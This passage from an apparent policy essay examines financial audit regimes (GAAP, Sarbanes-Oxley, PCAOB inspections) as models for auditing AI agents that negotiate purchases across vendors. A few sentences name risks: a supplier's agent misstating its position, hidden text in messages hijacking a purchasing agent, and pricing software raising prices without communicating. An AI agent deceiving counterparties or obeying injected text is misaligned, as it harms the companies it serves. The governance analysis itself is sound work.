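# Audit and standards regimes from other industries as models for governing AI agents across vendors

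## AI agents from many vendors, and the parts of an audit regime

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies and governments now run agents from many suppliers, often several at once. There are no common rules for what these agents must record, how to test them or who should check the results. Older industries have faced similar problems. Investors cannot count a company's inventory for themselves, shoppers cannot inspect a card processor's computers, and passengers cannot test an aircraft. In each case, an audit regime developed, which is a set of requirements, records, inspections and penalties that lets outsiders rely on something they cannot examine.

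### Who stands behind an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The software plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does the planning. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, feeds the results back and may pause for a person's approval. Two agents on the same model can therefore behave very differently if, for example, one can make payments unprompted and the other can only draft emails.

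Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products. It included only those that could make at least three tool calls on their own, change things on a computer, and do general-purpose work from loose instructions. A purchasing agent that only buys parts would fail the last test, but it can still commit real money, so a definition meant for audits has to include it.

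An AI agent involves three kinds of organisation. A developer trains the underlying model. A vendor sells or supplies the agent, which may run on another company's model. A deployer uses the agent in its own operations. One company can hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent and sells the agent. More often, different companies hold the roles. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells agents called Breeze that run only on OpenAI's models, and the businesses that turn them on are the deployers. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 products they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

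Suppose a company buys server hardware through a purchasing agent from one vendor, which rents the agent's model from a developer. The supplier sells through an agent from a second vendor, which also rents its model. The order involves six organisations if the vendors rent from different developers, or five if they rent from the same one. The company has no reliable way to find out which is the case.

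Companies already use AI agents on one side of a negotiation. Walmart uses agents from a vendor called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, who are still represented by a person. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) names other vendors that handle purchasing negotiations for Boeing and BP. Reid and colleagues treat negotiation between two agents as a near-term extension of a working system.

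### What the company cannot reconstruct or compare

Reid and colleagues describe an order that goes wrong. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 in a negotiation that runs for several days. During the negotiation, the person in charge realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected figure. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, which moves at human speed while the supplier may already be shipping.

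The cause is clear here because the example is invented. A real company would start with an unwelcome order and several possible explanations. The limit may have been out of date, or the model may have misread an instruction. The supplier's agent may have misstated its position to get a deal, or text hidden in its messages may have hijacked the purchasing agent. The two agents could also have interpreted a field labelled "authorised" or "deadline" differently, in which case each followed its own instructions correctly.

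To tell these apart, the company needs the messages, the limit in force at each moment, the model versions and the approvals on both sides. An audit trail is a record of who did what, when and on whose authority, complete enough to reconstruct events. The company holds only part of one, because it and the supplier each log only their own side and by default nothing links the two sets of logs. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity scheme, so that every agent can be traced to an accountable organisation, and a shared log in which each party cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. They note that a signature commits the signer to the record, which may still be false. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the example of a laptop purchase to arrive at similar requirements. They want the two agents to verify each other's identity before discussing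 stock or money, and an audit trail that can settle disputes afterwards.

The company's own part of the audit trail may also be limited. Twelve of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage cap. For many of the products sold to businesses, the public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

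After the bad order, the company might reasonably ask whether another vendor's agent would have done better, but it would struggle to find out. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 products and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the products. Only four products had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. These counts cover public material up to the end of 2025. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement, but that does little to help other customers.

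The missing comparison could save companies money. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller who lacked it over a quantity and a total payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, sometimes when one of them should have walked away. Agents on the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

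The split of the gains also depended on the developer. When one developer's models were on both sides, the buyer took on average 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the buyer and seller were top models from different developers, swapping their roles moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost checks that surround real purchasing systems, so a careful deployer should sign fewer loss-making contracts than their study found. The exact percentages will also become outdated as developers replace their models. The finding that results depend on the pairing should last, and it means that testing the purchasing agent alone would miss part of what the company wants to know. Results also depend on the deployer. The patience written into each agent's instructions explained 90% of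 the variation in the split in the experiment, so an auditor needs to see how the deployer configured the agent.

### Standards, audits, certificates and compatibility

People use several of the terms for these remedies loosely. A standard is a written set of requirements against which someone can check a product, a process or an organisation. A standard for electric kettles, for example, might cap the temperature of the handle. A conformance test is a repeatable test of whether a product meets the standard, such as a laboratory heating the kettle and measuring the temperature of its handle.

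If a kettle passes its assessment, the assessor can certify it. ISO, the international standards body, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* says these requirements can be stated in standards, regulations or contracts. Accreditation is confirmation by another body that the assessor is competent and impartial. It is optional, and an unaccredited assessor may be good, but the kettle's buyer has less evidence of that. ISO itself writes standards and certifies nobody, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is making a false claim.

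An audit is a systematic check of evidence by a qualified party, ending in a stated conclusion about a claim or about compliance with a standard. An auditor of a kettle maker, for example, would visit the factory, compare the test records with the kettles coming off the line, and question the staff. Assurance is the confidence that an outsider may take from the auditor's conclusion, and it depends heavily on how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step scale of assurance for AI developers.

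Interoperability lets agents connect to tools and to each other, but it doesn't ensure that they act safely or correctly. Two agents can exchange messages without error and still place the wrong order. Interoperability and safety are easy to confuse in agents because connection standards have spread faster than safety tests. Twenty of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' survey supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and six supported a protocol for messages between agents.

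Certificates similarly mislead buyers who do not ask what they cover. HubSpot lists several compliance certifications for Breeze, including SOC 2, which covers a service company's controls over its customers' data. It also reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. The server buyer cannot learn from either fact whether an agent will stay within a spending limit.

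### The six working parts

A regime that could help the company with the bad order needs six parts: requirements, records, a checker, someone to oversee the checker, a penalty, and a way to revise the rules. Industries have built some of these parts much better than others.

The requirements have to be specific enough for two checkers to reach the same answer. "An agent must confirm its spending limit immediately before it commits to a purchase" is specific enough, and would have prevented the order, while "Agents should be reliable" is too vague. Company accounting has the longest history of setting such rules among firms that would each prefer their own. The work has barely begun for agents. NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and shared protocols for them.

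A rule that agents must confirm limits is useless unless a log records when the agent confirmed the limit and what figure it found. The log's format must also allow someone to compare it with the supplier's log. The closest precedent for such records is automated trading, where software places orders faster than anyone can watch.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into three tasks that different parties can do: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Agents add a difficulty because the evidence is spread across the model, the vendor's software and the buyer's settings. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that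 builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. An auditor hired by the server buyer could examine the buyer's settings and perhaps the vendor's software, but would have to take the developer's word for the rest.

Auditors can be careless, and the fees their clients pay can bias them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want an equivalent for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

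The penalty can come from outside the courts. Customers can refuse to buy, and a gatekeeper, a party that can shut a firm out of a market or network, can enforce a standard by itself. Browser makers have this power over the companies that issue website certificates. In the server case, the marketplace could have it, since it could suspend any agent whose vendor failed an audit or kept no usable log.

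Rules for agents will also go out of date quickly. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) give the example of AutoGPT, a program that in early 2023 linked multiple runs of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. The model developer's evaluations had not anticipated this use. New software around an unchanged model had altered what needed testing. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a standing board to keep revising the standards, as in accounting and aviation. They call writing audit standards without such a board "actively harmful", because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. That seems too strong, since even a dated rule about spending limits would have stopped the order, and a board needs existing standards to revise.

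### Choosing industries to learn from

Only some audited industries are useful guides for governing AI agents. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes, nearly all of them American, from sectors that matter to critical infrastructure and produce many patents. Public bodies did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, checking was costly, information was sensitive, or a few firms dominated the market. The study identifies conditions that shape a regime, but it did not measure whether the regimes worked. For agents, four tests matter most.

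An industry that is a good model for governing AI agents has many competing firms, because a regulator can send resident inspectors to a handful of companies but needs common rules and a supply of auditors for hundreds. Its buyers cannot see the quality of what they are buying; when buyers can, sellers' reputations provide much of the protection that an audit would. Its products change so fast that a certificate can stop describing the product before the certificate's expiry date. Its failures hurt people other than the buyer and seller.

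The last condition matters because a buyer and seller can write a contract to protect themselves, but neither has much reason to protect anyone else, and sometimes both gain from the harm. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, at drivers' expense, after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no channel for communicating with each other.

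Few industries pass all four tests. An aircraft's quality is hard to see and its failure can harm outsiders, but few companies build aircraft, and a design can fly for decades. Thousands of competing firms produce company accounts, though accounting rules change slowly. Automated trading is the closest match to AI agents in speed.

Many vendors compete to sell AI agents, and their number is growing, but the underlying models come mostly from three developers, so there is less competition at that level. If the pattern that Stein and colleagues found holds here, private auditors under public supervision would suit the vendors, while the developers would need a public body that does some of the testing itself.

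## Financial reporting: common accounting rules and an outside opinion

People lend to companies and buy their shares based on published accounts. They depend on an auditor who has checked some of the figures, and on rules that make one company's "profit" mean roughly the same as another's. The United States took about seventy years to build this system, and Congress made most of its contributions after scandals.

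### How private accounting rules became compulsory

In the early twentieth century, no federal law specified what accounts American companies had to publish. L. R. Steel, a retail company in Buffalo, raised more than $25 million from about 60,000 small investors in the 1920s and went bankrupt when it emerged that its expenses far exceeded its profits. *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, a speech by a member of the PCAOB, the US audit oversight board, recounts this case and the Senate hearings that followed the 1929 crash. The senators wanted someone to answer for the accuracy of company accounts. Some favoured the directors, and others favoured government auditors. Arthur Carter, who ran the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, argued for independent accountants, which would bring firms like his a great deal of business. When Senator Alben Barkley asked who would audit the auditors, Carter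 answered, "our conscience".

Carter's side won. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to disclose its finances and register its securities before selling them to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires regular reports afterwards and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce both laws. The government review *Securities and Exchange Commission* explains that the annual reports must contain financial statements that follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and that independent accountants have audited.

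Congress gave the SEC the power to write accounting rules but put none of the principles in either law. The SEC left most of the work to accountants. A part-time committee of the profession issued bulletins from the late 1930s until the Accounting Principles Board replaced it in 1959. The board's members were also part-time, and many were partners in audit firms whose clients had a stake in its decisions. In 1962 the board told companies to spread the benefit of a new tax credit over several years. Some of the largest audit firms refused to go along, the SEC allowed both methods, and the board dropped the requirement.

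The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over in 1973 with full-time members. The SEC (1973) endorsed it and promised to keep looking to the private sector for leadership. The SEC treated FASB's standards as authoritative, which in practice made privately written rules compulsory for any company filing accounts with it. The SEC (2003) formally recognised the standards as "generally accepted", using criteria that Congress had by then put into law. These require that the standard setter be a private body, that most of its trustees have had no ties to an audit firm for two years, and that it have a procedure for changing its rules promptly by majority vote. The SEC kept the power to write rules itself but has rarely rejected one of FASB's.

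More than 140 jurisdictions, including every country in the European Union, instead require most listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards, written by a board in London. The two sets of rules can give different profits for the same business. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a product that it can show is feasible and likely to sell. Under the international rules, it records an asset and spreads the cost over later years. Under US rules, it generally deducts the whole $10 million at once. The two boards spent years trying to merge their rules and failed. Investors have coped because analysts can learn two published rulebooks, and since 2007 the SEC has accepted foreign companies' international accounts without a conversion to GAAP. Comparing companies would be much harder if each had its own rulebook, which is roughly the situation for anyone comparing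 AI agents today.

### From management's claims to the auditor's opinion

When a wholesaler reports that its customers owe it $80 million, its managers claim that the debts exist, that they belong to the company, that the customers will pay about this much, and that the list is complete. The auditor needs a different test for each claim. To check that the debts exist, the auditor picks entries in the accounts and looks for delivery notes, or asks the customers to confirm what they owe. Working from the accounts to the delivery notes can find an invented sale but not a forgotten one. To check that the list is complete, the auditor therefore picks delivery notes and looks for matching entries in the accounts, a test that would miss invented sales if used alone.

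The auditor also has to decide where errors are likely. Cash in a bank is easy to verify, while an estimate of how many customers will default leaves managers room to flatter the result. Textbooks express the planning as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% audit risk and sets inherent risk at 100%, the worst case. If the auditor does not rely on the company's controls, the tests may have only a 5% chance of missing the error. If the controls would catch half of such errors, that chance can rise to 10%. These percentages are judgements, and many auditors simply use "high", "medium" and "low".

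A "serious" error here means a material one, large enough to matter to someone relying on the report. US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably think that the correct information significantly changed the overall picture. Auditors need a materiality threshold in dollars before they can plan their work. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax, which is $3 million for the wholesaler. Several smaller errors could add up to that, so the auditor sets a lower limit for each part of the accounts, in this example $2 million for the customers' debts.

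A percentage threshold is only a starting point for judging whether an error is material. In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies and auditors against treating any error under 5% as harmless. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement or triggers a manager's bonus.

The $2 million limit also determines how many invoices the auditor must examine. One common method treats the $80 million as 80 million separate dollars, selects dollars at even intervals and examines the invoice to which each selected dollar belongs. For a 5% risk of missing an overstatement as large as the limit, the sample size is:

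sample size = amount tested × 3 ÷ limit = $80 million × 3 ÷ $2 million = 120

The factor of 3 comes from probability. If $2 million of the $80 million were false, each selected dollar would have a 2.5% chance of being false. The chance that none of the 120 selected dollars is false would be 0.975 to the 120th power, or about 4.8%. If good controls let the auditor accept a 10% risk of missing the error, the factor falls to 2.3 and the sample to 92 invoices.

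Each of the 120 selections represents about $667,000, so the auditor is certain to examine any invoice larger than that. If a $10,000 invoice in the sample is overstated by $1,000, the auditor assumes the same 10% error across the $667,000 it represents. This gives an estimated overstatement of about $67,000, before any allowance for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

To rely on the controls, the auditor must also test them. Suppose a manager must approve every new customer's credit. The auditor interviews the staff, watches the procedure and inspects past approvals. If 59 randomly chosen cases are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time.

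*In the Arena*, another speech by a PCAOB board member, notes that AI lets auditors analyse every transaction instead of taking a sample. That should suit AI agents, whose actions leave digital records, though testing every record cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded.

The audit ends with an opinion in one of four forms.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | How the wholesaler might get it |
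|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | It corrects the errors the auditor found |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | It overvalues the stock in one warehouse by $5 million and refuses to change the figure |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are misleading | It leaves out a heavily indebted subsidiary |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to give an opinion | It has lost most of its sales records |

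The SEC generally will not accept a listed company's accounts without a clean opinion, so auditors exert their power mostly in private arguments before publication, when the company can still change its figures. A clean opinion gives what auditors call reasonable assurance, a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. It does not mean that the company is well run or that its shares are a good buy.

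### Sarbanes-Oxley and the audit of internal control

In 2002, after Enron and several other companies collapsed amid accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify with every annual and quarterly report that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditor about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. Executives who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison under another section.

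Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Under section 404(a), managers assess these controls every year and publish the result, while under 404(b) the auditor tests them and gives a separate opinion. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. One such weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls, even if that year's accounts are correct.

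All listed companies must follow 404(a), but many are exempt from 404(b). The exemption covers companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares and many with annual revenue under $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can also be exempt for up to five years.

Audit firms do not bill separately for testing controls, so nobody knows exactly what it costs. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it and then levelled off. The burden can also grow over time. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, an increase the member blamed on the oversight board's demands. The board's officials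 replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

What companies and investors get for the money is less clear. GAO reviewed a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls in advance in 34% of cases. In the rest, they had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public. That is a poor record, though investors in about a third of the companies did get a warning that the accounts alone would not have given them.

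Comparing exempt companies with the rest doesn't settle the question. From 2014 to 2016, newly listed exempt companies made material corrections at an average rate of 4.0% a year, against 2.7% for mid-sized companies with audited controls. But the rate for other exempt companies was only 2.5%, and the newly listed ones may have made more corrections because they were less experienced. A better test became possible in 2020, when the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue. A 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues, cited by the SEC, found no significant difference in reporting quality between these companies and those that still had their controls audited. However, the SEC's staff concluded in 2011 that auditors' tests had exposed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed.

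Young, small, loss-making companies are the most likely to have weak controls, and the audit fee burdens them most. Allen (2025) told Congress that 404(b) may reduce both investment in innovation and innovative output at young firms. US law has mostly resolved this conflict by exempting such companies, and it may soon exempt much larger ones. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that must now have their controls audited. The companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that the exemption would depend partly on how long a company has reported to the SEC under its own name. GE Vernova, an energy company that split from General Electric in 2024, would qualify despite having $144 billion of publicly held shares.

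### What company accounts have that AI agents lack

Accounts from different companies are comparable because they share a few conventions much older than the SEC. They describe a defined entity over a fixed period, in money, using double entry. AI agents lack some of these conventions, and a common unit of measurement is the hardest to supply.

The reporting entity is usually a parent company together with every company it controls, which stops the parent from hiding debts in a subsidiary. Agents have no settled boundary of this kind. If a purchasing agent starts ten helper agents to collect quotes, one company might report one agent and another might report eleven. A rule could fix this by making the deployer report everything that agents do under its authority, including the work of helpers. The deployer would then need evidence from the vendor and the developer about the parts it cannot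 inspect. Similarly, when a company outsources its payroll, its financial auditor can rely on another auditor's report about the payroll provider.

Double entry means recording each transaction in at least two accounts, with equal totals on both sides. When a company buys $20,000 of servers on credit, its books show $20,000 more in equipment and $20,000 more in debt. If a clerk enters only one side, the books don't balance. The supplier's books should also show a matching claim for $20,000, which the auditor can ask the supplier to confirm. A fraudster can still invent both entries, so double entry is better at catching mistakes than fraud.

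Some of this protection applies automatically when an agent spends money, because its purchases go through the company's books, but deleting a file or misleading a supplier creates no accounting entries that have to balance. The shared, signed log that Reid and colleagues propose would at least let an auditor check the other party's record against the company's.

A fixed reporting period is easy to copy, and its length is a matter of convention. Companies now report every quarter, and the SEC (2026) has proposed letting them report every six months. A deployer could publish its agents' failures on either schedule. But accounts describe the past, and a correct figure for last year's sales stays correct. Someone choosing an agent wants to know how it will behave next month, and past failures may not show that because the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

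Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Sampling has the same problem, because if the vendor changes the model in July, purchases from the first half of the year are weak evidence about purchases in the second half.

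Accountants measure trucks, buildings and unpaid bills in money, so they can add them together, and the wholesaler's auditor can use one $3 million threshold for errors in any of them. Agents' errors have no common unit. A company can put a price on an order that went $10,000 over the limit, but it has no agreed way to add that to a leaked customer record and a job applicant whom the agent rejected unfairly. Without a total, buyers cannot rank vendors by a single figure, and auditors cannot set an error threshold at 5% of it.

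Counting incidents would treat trivial and grave failures alike, and weighting them by severity would help only if everyone accepted the same weights. Courts and insurers put prices on many kinds of harm, but often years later, and the price depends heavily on the victim and the country.

I would be wrong to treat this as fatal, however, because accountants have never fully settled how to measure things either.

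FASB has existed since 1973. When it set out its basic concepts, it left the chapter on measuring assets and liabilities until last, according to Bloomberg Law's *FASB to publish final Conceptual Framework chapter this summer*. Investors have found accounts useful even though gaps remain. For example, companies often leave valuable things they have created themselves, such as patents, off their balance sheets. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that FASB voted in May against a project on accounting for research and development, including work on AI tools.

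Reporting on agents could likewise start without one unit for measuring every kind of failure. A standard could set a separate threshold for each kind, such as any payment more than $1,000 over its limit, or any leak of personal data. Buyers could then compare vendors on each kind of failure.

The thresholds would often have to be stricter than those for a company's controls. If an auditor checks 59 purchases and finds no breach, that supports a claim that the agent breaks its limit less than 5% of the time. An agent that makes 10,000 purchases a month could still break its limit almost 500 times a month. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 purchases and find no breach, and might as well use software to check every purchase.

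### Proposals to copy the system for AI

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. Many replies drew on finance. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) lists their suggestions, including an AI version of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Public companies that build or use AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment. Oversight boards would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Auditors would also disclose their methods and terms of engagement, because AI audits may differ widely in what they examine.

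NTIA considers the financial reporting system relatively effective, and the accounting firm PwC called it the "gold standard" in its reply. PwC would presumably like to sell AI audits, so Senator Barkley's suspicion of Carter applies to PwC too, although Carter's proposal turned out to be workable.

Brundage and colleagues borrow from finance more selectively. They want auditors to examine a developer's practices as a whole, including its internal use of AI, and to choose their own measures where the company's are inadequate. A financial auditor, by contrast, must apply GAAP even if another definition of profit seems better. AI auditors need to choose their own measures while common ones are missing, but as a result, two competent auditors could publish conclusions that buyers cannot compare.

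Copying section 404 before there are common measures has a more serious drawback. In a financial audit, the controls protect figures that the auditor also tests directly. An AI audit limited to controls would have no such figures to test, so a vendor could document every approval meeting and still sell an agent that overspends. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that Sarbanes-Oxley already puts process ahead of performance too often. That complaint would apply more strongly to AI unless auditors also tested what the agents did.

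Cost is the other obvious objection. An extra $219,000 a year would be trivial for OpenAI but could put a vendor with a dozen employees out of business. Exempting small vendors, as 404(b) exempts small companies, would leave a large gap, because a tiny vendor's agent can have authority over a large customer's money. It would make more sense to base the exemption on what the agent can do. An agent that can commit $20,000 on its own would need the audit whatever the size of its vendor, while one that only drafts emails for a person to approve could be exempt.

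## Auditor independence: who pays the auditor and who inspects the work

A listed American company chooses its auditor and pays the fee, although the audit is mainly for investors. This auditee-pays model gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor finds that a wholesaler has overvalued the stock in its warehouse by $5 million, and the wholesaler refuses to correct the figure. If the auditor insists, the wholesaler can look for another firm next year, and the investors who would benefit from the correction have no part in the dispute.

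Auditors also have reasons to be strict. A firm that approves false accounts can face lawsuits and lose the reputation that makes its opinion worth buying. But those consequences fall on the whole firm, often years later, and only if someone discovers the error. The partner in charge of the audit can lose the client immediately by refusing to approve the accounts.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, noted that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. That autumn Enron admitted that it had overstated several years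 of profits by nearly $600 million in total, and in December it went bankrupt.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had almost no staff or clients left. The trial was about the shredding, so it did not settle whether the consulting fees had corrupted the audit. Even without those fees, the audit fee would have given Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

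The big accounting firms were still reviewing one another's work when Enron went bankrupt. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review within weeks of the bankruptcy. Even a former PCAOB member who is very critical of the board accepts, in a piece for the Cato Institute, that self-regulation had failed.

Andersen's collapse left four giant audit firms, known as the "Big Four": Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC. The companies they audit make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). If a regulator closed another of these firms, many large companies would struggle to find an auditor, so the harshest penalty is hard to use.

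### How the PCAOB checks audit firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB in 2002 to replace self-regulation. It is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its five board members and approves its budget and standards. It gets most of its money from fees on listed companies, so it does not depend on the audit firms for funding.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and inspects other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one of these inspections, which covered parts of 64 audits. The inspectors chose 48 for their risks and 12 at random, and a special team picked the other four to look at topics such as the use of offshore staff. The inspectors read Deloitte's files and its clients'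 public reports, but they had no direct access to the clients' managers or books.

They found serious deficiencies in three of the 64 audits. In one, Deloitte had tested no controls over the prices that a consumer-goods company used to record some of its revenue, and had used too small a sample to test the revenue of one business unit.

Before the PCAOB publishes a report, the audit firm has 30 days to challenge the draft. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version. Any criticism of the firm's overall quality control stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. That gives the firm a good reason to fix it, but it also keeps companies choosing an auditor from seeing some of the most useful findings.

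The PCAOB can fine firms and individual accountants, bar them from auditing listed companies, and revoke a firm's registration. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 33 enforcement actions over audits in 2025, with $17.6 million in penalties. Only five of these actions came after the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and they accounted for less than 2% of the penalties.

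### What the deficiency rates measure

The PCAOB's most widely quoted figure is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors judged that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. Jha reports that this rate fell for most kinds of firm in 2025.

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
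| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these rates do not measure the share of all audits that are deficient. A deficiency also does not mean the accounts were wrong, and none of the three findings against Deloitte led a client to correct its accounts.

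The PCAOB also warns against comparing one year with another, because the mix of audits changes. It inspected 232 firms in 2024 and 143 in 2025. Small firms tend to have higher deficiency rates, so inspecting fewer of them would lower the overall rate even if no firm had improved.

A change in the mix of firms cannot explain the fall within the Big Four. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have lowered their rate to 14–17%, and that a drop from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request. Its main clue is that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, and confidentiality rules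 prevent outsiders from checking it.

Other figures make the fall look less strange. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, so 8% is not far outside their past range. Rates also fell at small firms, which have little influence in Washington. Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient with everyone, though general leniency should also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks.

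### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian struck out the provision, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB*. Williams resigned in July at the request of the SEC's chair, and George Botic served as acting chair until Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026. Botic is the only member of the old board the SEC kept. The PCAOB also cut its 2026 budget by 9% and its board members' pay by about half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

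The former board member who wrote for the Cato Institute would still prefer to fold the PCAOB into the SEC. One objection is that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025 without needing congressional approval. Another is that inspectors penalise missing paperwork even when the auditor reached the right conclusion. According to the article, about 27% of enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 concerned minor matters such as late forms. Deficiency rates also rose while companies were correcting their accounts less often, from which the former board member concludes that inspectors were measuring the wrong thing.

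The argument about corrections is weak because inspections may have made auditors more careful, leaving companies with less to correct, and because undetected errors are never corrected. The complaint about paperwork is stronger. RSM, an audit firm, told the PCAOB that inspections should concentrate on auditors' judgement in critical areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). But inspectors who arrive months after an audit can only assess work that the auditor wrote down.

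In a speech in December 2025, Botic defended the PCAOB by arguing that without it investors would lose inspections, updates to auditing standards and some useful disclosures about audits. Some critics want the PCAOB to do more. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked it to write rules for accounting firms owned by private equity funds, since such owners may put short-term profit ahead of careful audits.

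Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that this could lead to more inspections. Using these assessments would also make inspectors rely more on what the firms tell them, which was the weakness of the system that Congress replaced.

### The experiment in Gujarat

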